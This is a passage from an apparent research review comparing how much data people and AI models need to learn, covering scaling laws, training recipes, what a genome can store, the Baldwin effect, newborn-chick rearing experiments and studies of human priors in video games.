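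However, the size of the imitation depends on what it is built from. Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters. Their model, the expressive leaky memory neuron, uses units whose memory fades slowly. A large cortical cell has thousands of synapses, so this is roughly a few parameters per synapse. Many of an imitation's parameters describe how that type of cell behaves, rather than anything the animal has learned, and would be much the same for every cell of the type and in every rat.

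Patel's argument does not depend on how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse, because the infinite-size limit covers any number, provided that the brain follows the same scaling law as a transformer. Even at 1,000 parameters per synapse, the brain would move only a few rows down the table.

The answer depends on whether the scaling law for transformers also applies to the brain. Byrnes grants that it is coherent to view the brain as an enormous language model, and that this could explain both why people need less data and why AI has not caught up. He rejects this view because brains differ from such models in many ways besides size, including how they keep learning, how they plan and how the cortex is wired. If he is right, the brain might need less data at any size, and the law for transformers could not be used to predict how much.

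### Repeated passes, regularisation and ensembles

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that saw each piece of text about once. When text is scarce and computation is not, an engineer can do better than that, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measures how much better. The question is practical because the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%.

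The experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person's words. The baseline approach was to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both changes lowered the loss at first, then raised it. With too many passes, a model overfits, which means that it learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. Larger models overfitted too, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this approach was 3.75.

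The remedy was stronger weight decay, an old technique that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so that only weights the data keeps supporting stay large. Most developers had carried over the usual setting of 0.1 from earlier recipes, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an extrapolated value of 3.43 at infinite size. The excess above that value shrank nearly in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in the Chinchilla fit.

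Splitting the parameters among several models worked better still. In an ensemble, separately trained models each score the possible next tokens, and the program averages the scores. Three models of 300 million parameters had a lower loss than the one extrapolated for a single infinitely large model, possibly because each model tends to learn only a few of the useful patterns in the data, and a different random start leads it to different ones. The estimated loss for infinitely many models, each infinitely large, was 3.17.

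The baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure is an extrapolation based on another extrapolation. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times the data. They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays about the same as the data grows. If that holds, a better training recipe reduces the data needed by a constant factor but does not change how quickly performance improves with more data.

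The final model does not need to be large. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a model trained partly on text from a single model of the same size outperformed the model that generated the text. Neither of the newly trained models learned from additional human writing, so the gains came from computation.

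A test on mathematics saved more data. The group took an existing 3-billion-parameter model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6% on three sets of problems, against 39.2% for an ordinary run on 73 billion tokens, which the group counts as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

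Together, these savings would reduce a person's advantage by a factor of at most about 840, which is 163 for size multiplied by 5.17 for the better recipe. Measured against 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the advantage would shrink from between 50,000 and 500,000 to between 60 and 600. The true remainder is probably larger, at least if words are the right thing to count, because the 5.17 already includes some of the benefit of size and the calculation assumes the most extreme overtraining.

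These methods also seem unlikely to explain how people learn. An ensemble of five models requires five full training runs, each with many passes over the same text, whereas a child hears most sentences only once.

Ordinary improvements in model design have also done little for data efficiency so far. Patel and Han trained small models using the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better model recipes cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. If a saving in computation splits evenly between parameters and tokens, as the 20-to-1 rule implies, six years of better recipes reduced the tokens needed by a factor of only 1.9. Patel and Han caution that the main value of the improvements in model design was to make very large training runs possible, which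 tests on small models cannot show.

### Making training data from nothing, or from old data

Other researchers use computation to create extra data. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, although many of them express the same idea in different ways. In a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of similar documents in the training text and train a model to write one member of a pair when given the other. They then run this model over the whole collection and add its output to the training data. To do well, the model has to identify a document's theme and write something else on it, perhaps in another genre or from another angle.

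The tests used models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, with training runs of up to a trillion tokens. The comparison model trained on the same number of tokens, but repeated the original text. Adding the synthetic documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, 60% of that improvement is what about 6 times as much real text would give, rather than 12 times. The method is not quite self-contained, since it relies on an outside model to identify similar documents.

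In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by training models on data that contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change step by step according to one local rule. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own random rule, and threw out those whose histories were too simple or too chaotic. To predict what such a grid will do next, a model has to infer the rule from the steps so far and apply it, because it can't rely on facts or vocabulary.

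After about 160 million tokens of this, the model trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from random weights, and its final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was up to 6% lower. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much, helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

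A factor of 1.5 is small beside the human advantage, but the experiment matters more for how it achieved the saving. The learning rule and the size of the network stayed the same, while the model gained a prior, a readiness to look for hidden rules, that contained nothing from the later task. Unlike ensembles, this took very little computation. Evolution might have supplied such a prior without building in anything about language or card games.

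### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Recent figures from OpenAI look at first like evidence that models have begun to learn much more efficiently. Pachocki (2026) published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argued that AI companies should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February and by about 17% a year afterwards.

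But the record plots loss against release date. In the Chinchilla formula, loss can fall because N or D rose, or because a better method or better text changed the constants. Only a better method would make the learner itself more sample-efficient. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and so applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. This mundane explanation fits the dates. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise notes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons across the early models, and Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suspicion,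 though OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to competence. Kaplan (2026), who published a similar curve for Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. For the comparison with people, it would be useful to know how many training tokens were used for each point on these curves. If two models of the same size reached different losses from the same amount of equally good text, the one with the lower loss would be more data-efficient.

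## What evolution can store in a genome

Even on the most favourable assumptions about size and training recipes, people would still need about 60 times less data than language models. Inherited knowledge might account for the remaining gap, on the view that evolution was the brain's pretraining. How far this can be true depends on how much of our ancestors' experience fits in a genome.

### Three billion letters

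The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, would be right if each base pair took up a byte.) Only part of this information concerns the brain. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told Patel that much of the genome goes towards keeping a cell working, including getting energy and recycling waste, and that people share many of those genes with yeast.

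Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, works out what a full wiring list would need. It takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, to pick out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup>. Recording the target of every synapse would therefore take

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strengths of the connections. Even a single bit per synapse, recording whether it is weak or strong, would take 17,000 times the genome's capacity. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that would be far too small.

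The complete wiring of a very small brain, by contrast, can fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which has about 90,000 entries, and its genome can hold 200 million bits. Its wiring is nearly the same from one individual to the next.

Patel concludes that evolution cannot have stored pretrained parameters, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. This rules out a literal list of weights, but it is a weaker argument against inherited knowledge. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold a language model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The largest GPT-2 had that many parameters and could write fluent English. The part of the genome that shapes the brain is smaller, but it could still hold a lot of knowledge if development had a way to unpack it.

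### Short rules with large effects

A few lines of code can give a network a strong prior. A layer that receives a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a map of the same size has 2.5 billion weights if every input connects to every output. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the whole image, and if the filter is three pixels by three, the layer has nine weights. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, so a network that can recognise a cat on the left of a picture doesn't have to learn it again for the right, even though the code contains no information about cats. Zador notes that the idea came partly from studies of the visual cortex, and expects there are other constraints of this kind to find.

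Development can also supply detail that the genome leaves out. According to *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), some tissues grow by producing many variants and keeping those that work. A new limb can therefore evolve without separate mutations in all the systems that serve it. The result differs between individuals, so *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) treats a genome as specifying a range of possible wiring diagrams rather than one.

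### Animals that are competent at birth

Zador argues that most animals have too little time to learn the skills they show early in life, even from unlabelled experience. A colt walks within hours, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and a spider is ready to hunt at birth. He is replying to the many AI researchers who inferred that children have a powerful algorithm for learning from unlabelled experience. They inferred this because children cannot be relying on labelled examples. Engineers used 10 million of them for one visual system, and to get that many, a child would have to ask a question every two seconds while awake for a year.

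Deer mice provide more controlled evidence. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In lecture slides, Zador concludes that "animal learning is no better than machine learning" and that animals' advantage is innate structure.

These cases show that a genome can store behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about the speed of learning. A spider that hunts at birth did not learn to hunt, so it is not an example of learning from little data. To explain how a person picks up a new card game, inherited structure would have to make later learning faster. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, is a better example. Each of its place cells becomes active when the animal is in a particular spot, and a map of space appears the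 first time a rat pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to form a map is innate, but the rat still has to form a new map for each environment. Monkeys that have never seen a face likewise prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

### Growing a large network from a small one

The genomic bottleneck algorithm tests how much skill can survive this kind of compression. Shuvaev and colleagues gave every neuron in a large network a label, a string of binary digits representing the molecular markers on a real cell. A small network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all the weights. A bigger brain requires little more than longer labels, since N neurons need only log<sub>2</sub> N digits each, or 37 for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons.

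Training alternates between the two networks. The large one practises its task for a while, and the small one then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can. Its imperfect copy becomes the large network's next starting point. The researchers repeated this 500 times in the image tests. The goal is to make the following quantity small:

J = E<sub>0</sub> + λH

E<sub>0</sub> is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and reduced the error.

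Before any training, the digit-reading network described earlier was 94% accurate with a genome of about 2,000 parameters and 79% accurate with one of 613, a 1,038-fold compression. For colour photographs, which need a deeper network, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. In the video game BeamRider, the score before training stayed close to the trained score up to about 3,500-fold compression.

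Transfer to new tasks depended on which layers the network inherited. A network that inherited compressed versions of all nine layers from the photograph task learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. Copying every weight directly did no better, although it transferred 92 times as many numbers. When only the first layer was inherited, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights, presumably because those layers were specific to the old categories.

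Compression also removed abnormal ways of moving. Ordinary training often taught a simulated cheetah to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Cheetahs with compressed starting weights ran normally, and they adapted much faster than those with uncompressed weights when the researchers raised gravity by half. The weights were compressed only 4.9-fold. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a related effect in a network trained on a series of tasks. Its generated weights kept a simple structure throughout, while directly trained weights became much more complicated in the parts added last.

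A control experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues complicates the claim that the genome passed on knowledge. When they shuffled the digit network's inherited weights, the network lost its initial skill but still learned markedly faster. Shuffling preserves only the overall distribution of weight values, so some of the benefit to learning may need just a few well-chosen numbers to set that distribution, and no information about wiring.

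The method also differs from evolution because it copies what the large network has learned back into the genome, which animals cannot do with their synapses. The experiments show that compact genomes exist for these tasks, but not that natural selection could find them. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that partly fills this gap. They used an evolutionary search to set the connection probabilities between cell types, and obtained networks that could control movement without learning.

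### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence inheritance even though animals don't copy what they learn into their genomes. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for selection to favour descendants that need to learn less of it. The behaviour may eventually become innate.

The classic demonstration is *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987), which simulates animals with 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene marked 1 makes the connection correct, a 0 makes it wrong, and a ? lets the animal set it during its life. Only one of the 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) combinations of connections works. Selection has no partial success to build on, because a network with 19 correct connections is as useless as one with none.

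The population has 1,000 animals, whose genes start out as about a quarter 1s, a quarter 0s and half ?s. Each animal gets up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and stops if it finds the right setting. Its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, is

1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000

where g is the number of guesses it used. Fitness is 20 for an animal with all 20 connections correct from birth and 1 for an animal that never succeeds. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, but not the settings that the parents found.

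*Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (Belew, 1990) calculated that about two animals in the first generation should succeed. That is enough to start the process, because an animal with more correct genes has fewer switches to guess, so it succeeds sooner and leaves more offspring. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the 0s have gone by about the twentieth generation, and the genes are about 55% 1s and 45% ?s. Without learning, the population never solved the problem.

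The remaining ?s show the trade-off between inheritance and learning. An animal with three switches needs eight guesses on average, which lowers its fitness by only 0.15 points out of 20, so there is almost no pressure to make those last connections innate. This weak pressure doesn't fully explain why the population is still 45% ?s, since nine switches lower an animal's fitness by about eight points. Chance also plays a part because the simulation has no mutation, so once every animal has a ? at some position, a 1 can never return there.

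Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. Showing that learned behaviour becomes innate requires the ?s to disappear as well. They ran the simulation until all the animals were genetically identical, and the fully innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate the chance of this without learning at about one in 10 million. The Baldwin effect is therefore very large in this model, but most runs still ended with something left to learn. Allowing more than the best number of guesses, around 250 here, made a fully innate solution less likely, because easy learning removes the advantage of being born with the solution.

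A more recent experiment found the same pattern with a more capable learner. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) evolved computer programs and fitted a learner to their outputs from scratch in each generation. After 100 generations, the programs still performed worse on their own than with the learner, while programs that evolved without a learner came to do the task themselves.

Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no gradual path, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains such all-or-nothing problems. The model also has one gene for each connection, and the human genome has far too few genes for that. In a large brain, selection could make part of a behaviour innate only if short rules can express that part.

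### Pretraining, hyperparameters or training signals

Patel suggests, as an alternative to the pretraining view, that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Marblestone mainly emphasizes the training signals.

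| Evolution as | What the genome mainly stores | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Compressed skills and knowledge | Competence before experience; an advantage on ancient tasks that fades on new ones |
| A search for hyperparameters | Brain size, layout and learning rule | Little skill at birth; efficient learning in every domain, old or new |
| A search for training signals | Rewards and other targets for learning | Little skill at birth in the areas that learn; detailed innate wiring in the areas that produce the signals |

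The colt and the spider fit the first row, but human children fit it badly, at least for walking. Dupoux and colleagues describe how infants roll, crawl and wobble by trial and error before they walk steadily, whereas a colt has much the same skill on its first day. A skill can appear late without being learned, just as adult teeth do, so childhood alone doesn't show that the genome stored little. But childhood puts an animal at a disadvantage. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, within several dozen generations, animals with high innate ability replaced those that had to learn everything. The researchers acknowledge that the model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

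Zador suggests that learning is advantageous when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but not the location of this year's fruit. For people, much of what changes is culture. Belew treats culture as a third store of knowledge, which changes more slowly than what one person learns but faster than the genome. A long childhood gives people access to that store and also explains how they can become good at programming, a skill their evolutionary ancestors never had.

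Genetic evidence favours the second and third rows for the human brain. Marblestone told Patel that few genes separate people from chimpanzees, which is easier to understand if the main change was more of the same cortex. He compares this to neural network code, which is hardly longer for eight layers than for six. Rewards can be compact too. Patel imagines a thousand of them at one line of code each, which at 80 characters a line would take up 80 kilobytes, about a hundredth of a per cent of the genome.

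Marblestone also cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. The cortex seems to reuse a modest set of types, while regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain thousands of unusual ones. Byrnes calls those regions the steering subsystem because he thinks they supply mostly innate rewards and reflexes. His learning subsystem consists of the cortex and other areas that learn from a nearly blank start. Wiring that forms without learning needs cells with distinct molecular markers, so the surveys are good evidence that innate detail is concentrated outside the cortex. They are weaker evidence of what that detail is for, because a flinch or a sense of direction needs innate wiring as much as a reward does.

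The descriptions can all be partly right. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) treats evolution as tuning a brain's initial state for both reflexes and the potential to learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that evolution "might actually have an edge" over pretraining in supplying the emotions that guide decisions.

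However, if evolution mainly contributed knowledge, a pretrained model should have caught up, and should learn its next skill from about as little data as a person does. Patel's point about how much it takes to teach a model each additional skill counts against this prediction for in-weight learning, but much less for in-context learning.

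## Experiments that equalise or remove prior knowledge

To separate inherited knowledge from the ability to learn, experimenters can give an animal and a network the same experience from birth. They can also change how much prior knowledge a learner can use, by hiding the cues that people's knowledge depends on or by building similar knowledge into a program.

Much of this work concerns what psychologists call core knowledge. Elizabeth Spelke and others propose that infants have a few separate systems, innate or very early to develop, for reasoning about objects, agents and their goals, number, and space. The object system includes permanence (a thing still exists when it is out of sight) and solidity (one thing cannot pass through another). Infants represent hidden objects by 3.5 months and notice violations of solidity within their first half-year, according to *Training Object Permanence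 in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). These ages don't settle whether the knowledge is innate, because by 3.5 months an infant has been awake for roughly a thousand hours in which it could have learned. Nativists and empiricists both accept that genes supply priors, as *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) points out. Nativists think the priors concern particular matters such as objects and number, while empiricists think they are general-purpose.

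### Chicks in a room with one object

Chickens can walk on the day they hatch and need no parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see. In 2013, Justin Wood reported an experiment with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Newly hatched chicks imprint on such an object, meaning they become attached to it and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed that object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

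In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that the chicks scored 79% when their object appeared from the familiar angle and 69% when it appeared from new ones, where guessing would score 50%. The chicks did this even though the unfamiliar object was often the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what they had seen before.

Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around it at random. They collected 10,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions (two objects, each from two ranges of angles) and trained an 18-layer convolutional network on one condition at a time, starting from random weights and using no labels. The most successful methods made altered copies of each image and trained the network to produce similar outputs for them. The researchers then froze the network,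 trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart, and tested the classifier on angles left out of its training. These networks did about as well as the chicks, and the researchers concluded that such networks were no more "data hungry" than newborn animals.

Not every comparison from the laboratory matched the models' training data to the chicks' experience this closely. In *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) used a training set of 240,000 images showing both objects from all 12 ranges of angles, far more variety than any chick saw in its first week.

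A convolutional network has a built-in prior about space, so the next step was to try vision transformers, which lack it. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used 80,000 images per condition and a training signal that treats frames close together in time as views of the same thing. The transformers also matched the chicks, which extended the 2021 conclusion about recognition to models without the spatial prior.

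*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. It reports scores between 68.5% and 82.6% for five training methods. The group also revises Wood's 2013 interpretation that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any angle. It now thinks general machinery for learning from how views change over time is enough.

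### How much the classifier contributed

The same study measured networks before and after training, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

| Convolutional network | Score with random weights | Score after training in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, time-based training signal | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

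The 34-layer network with random weights scored higher on new angles than the chicks did. The prior in its architecture explains part of the difference, and the classifier explains the rest. The classifier was trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas the chicks received no labels.

Pandey and colleagues recognised the problem and tried two stricter tests. In the first, they trained the classifier on a single range of angles, and scores fell but stayed well above chance. In the second, they trained a decoder without labels to reconstruct images of the one familiar object, then checked whether its errors were smaller on that object than on the unfamiliar one. They were for the convolutional network and for three of four transformers. The difference was reliable but small. For the convolutional network, the reported statistics imply a gap of about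 a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, a random image of the familiar object would have a smaller error than a random image of the unfamiliar one only about 57% of the time.

The networks therefore learned something useful about shape in a room with one object, but the evidence that they learned as much as the chicks is weaker than the main scores suggest. The task also cannot show which learning algorithm the brain uses, because networks passed it using very different learning methods, including one that does not send errors backward through the whole network.

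### What counts as one sample

A chick's visual experience is continuous, so the researchers had to decide how to divide it into samples. They adopted a proposal that the visual system learns in steps of about 100 milliseconds. If each step counts as one image, a chick takes in 36,000 images an hour, or about 3 million in its first week if it sleeps half the time.

By that count, a network trained on 80,000 images had the equivalent of 2.2 waking hours of experience, and the chick had nearly 40 times as much. The best network stopped improving at about 20,000 images. However, training went through the images 100 times, so a network with 80,000 images processed 8 million in total, more than the chick did. Whether the network used less data than the chick therefore depends on whether repeats count, just as the comparison for AlphaZero depended on whether its games against itself counted.

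Some of the chick's 3 million images are repeats too. One back-and-forth movement of the object lasts 60 steps, and the second half shows the same angles in reverse, so a chick that never moved would get about 30 distinct views. Any other views come from the chick's own movement. The chicks were given 3 million images, but the experiment did not look for the smallest number they need.

Pandey, Wood and Wood tested the value of that movement. Before training, their transformers grouped unfamiliar objects by colour. After training on 80,000 views from a chamber with one object, they grouped them by shape, unless the researchers had restricted where the virtual animal could look or go. One possible objection is that the training program randomly changed the colours in most images, which teaches a network to disregard colour. The group answers that a simulated retina can replace these artificial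 changes.

Chicks also cannot learn equally well from every kind of visual input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

### When the network has to act

The networks described so far only processed images, while the chicks had to walk to the right screen. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used networks to control virtual chicks, with very different results. All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the 312 artificial ones did. Across new angles, 87% of the real chicks recognised their object, compared with 5% of the artificial ones. Another 21% of the artificial chicks preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the original image.

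This failure may have come from the training signal, which rewarded the artificial chicks for novelty and so gave them little reason to stay near the most familiar thing in the room. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) instead made the reward proportional to how much of the view the object filled, and nearly all their artificial chicks learned to approach it.

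The new task was to separate an object from its background. For five days, real chicks saw one object rotating, always in front of the same picture. They still recognised the object against other pictures, but none of the artificial chicks could. The basic version of the artificial chick performed at chance when both objects appeared on new backgrounds.

Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, a simulated retina that responds to change, a network with short-term memory, and ten times as much training. If each time step counts as one 100-millisecond sample, the longer training provided 10 million samples, more than four times what a chick gets in five days. None of these changes worked, and neither did visual networks pretrained by other developers on large image or video collections. Parts of those pretrained networks separated the object from the background, but the artificial chicks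 did not learn to rely on those parts.

This is good evidence for a prior, because the still images alone gave no reason to treat the object and picture as separate. The object moved and the picture did not, which was the useful clue. The researchers suspect that chicks are predisposed to group whatever moves together. A convincing test would add that predisposition to the artificial chicks and leave their learning algorithm unchanged. The retina and the short-term memory were attempts at this, but the retina compares successive images, so the background also appears to change whenever the animal moves its head.

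### Object permanence against the evidence

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2024) tested core knowledge more directly. Eight chicks spent their first four days with a virtual object that was never hidden. Then two screens rose from the virtual floor and the object went behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute beside the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and moved away with the object hidden behind it, and seven of the eight chicks followed the correct screen.

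Eight more chicks took part in the second experiment, four raised in a normal world and four in a world with an unnatural rule. In the unnatural world, when the object went behind one screen, it always came out from behind the other. All four chicks raised there saw this happen thousands of times, but when tested, they still waited beside the screen where the object had disappeared.

The chicks may simply go to the last place they saw the object, without any expectation about where it is now, though the sliding screen in the first experiment makes that less likely. In either case, they had a strong tendency that did not come from seeing either kind of hiding event, and thousands of contrary examples did not change it. A learner with no such prior could have picked up the unnatural rule as easily as the normal one. The chicks' sample efficiency on this problem was terrible because their prior,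 which suits the real world well, conflicted with the unnatural rule. The prior is not completely fixed, though. In other experiments, chicks raised with objects that jumped about in plain view had impaired object permanence.

A prior like this need not take up much space in the genome if the brain can generate its own training data. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Wood and colleagues note that these waves are compact and move along continuous paths, much as objects do. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small transformers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in newborn animals. Like the cellular automata used to prepare language models, the waves contained nothing from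 the later task. The result supports a learned origin for some basic features of vision, but sensitivity to edges and shapes is much simpler than expecting a hidden object to reappear.

Video-generating models have not reliably acquired the same expectation from experience of the outside world alone. Zhang and colleagues describe objects in generated videos that vanish behind a screen and reappear in impossible places. They made 1.5 million five-second animations, about 2,100 hours in total, and trained an existing model further on them. In blind comparisons by 20 people, the model ranked third of 14 systems and first among the four that continue a given video. The test scenes came from the same 150 scene generators as the training data, so the ranking does not establish that the model acquired a general expectation about objects. The ranking is also relative, so it does not show how often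 the model gets the physics right.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Experimenters can make a person's prior knowledge less useful, even though they cannot prevent the person from acquiring it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) created a simple platform game with ladders, enemies and a key, and told players only the controls. Players normally finished in under two minutes.

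The researchers then made versions with the same structure but different pictures. To remove meaning, they replaced the ladders, enemies and key with plain coloured blocks. They hid which things were objects by filling empty space with similar blocks, and hid affordances (what a player can do with a thing, such as climb it) by making platforms and ladders look like their surroundings. Another version turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downward. People took over 20 minutes to finish the hardest version. General knowledge, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth investigating, mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

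The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program that received extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Most of the changes hardly affected it, since it started with no knowledge of ladders or keys. It did worse when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

This program needed about 4 million actions, or 37 hours of continuous play, to solve the original game. That is over 1,000 times as long as a person took on the same version and roughly 100 times as long as a person took on the hardest version. Hiding the familiar cues therefore reduced the gap between person and program from about three orders of magnitude to about two.

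People in the hardest version still had plenty of useful knowledge, so the remaining factor of 100 doesn't necessarily come from a better learning algorithm. They knew that they were playing a game, that it had a goal, and that a wall they had bumped into would still be there on the next attempt. They could also remember a fatal mistake after making it once. The experiment measures how much certain priors help people, but it can't measure how a person would learn with no priors, because it changes only the screen and not the player's brain.

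### Building knowledge into a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) instead gave a program called EMPA built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. They then compared it with people on 90 simple video games. EMPA learned new games within minutes of play, about as quickly as people did, while the deep networks in the comparison needed far more play.

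EMPA starts with a language for describing possible games. A description specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how a player wins or loses. For example, red squares might chase the player and blue ones might disappear when touched. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to raise the probability of descriptions that fit what has happened and lower the probability of the rest. It explores by bringing together objects whose interaction it has not yet observed. It then simulates possible moves under the most likely descriptions and picks a promising plan.

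If touching a red square ends the game, EMPA can infer from that one collision that every red square is dangerous, because the language it uses to describe games gives all objects of one type the same behaviour. A network that starts from random weights has to learn from pixels that objects exist.

The program had two advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. It also described games in a language closely related to the one the researchers had used to write them, so the correct description was always among the possibilities it could consider. People start with a much wider range of possibilities, most of them irrelevant to any particular game.

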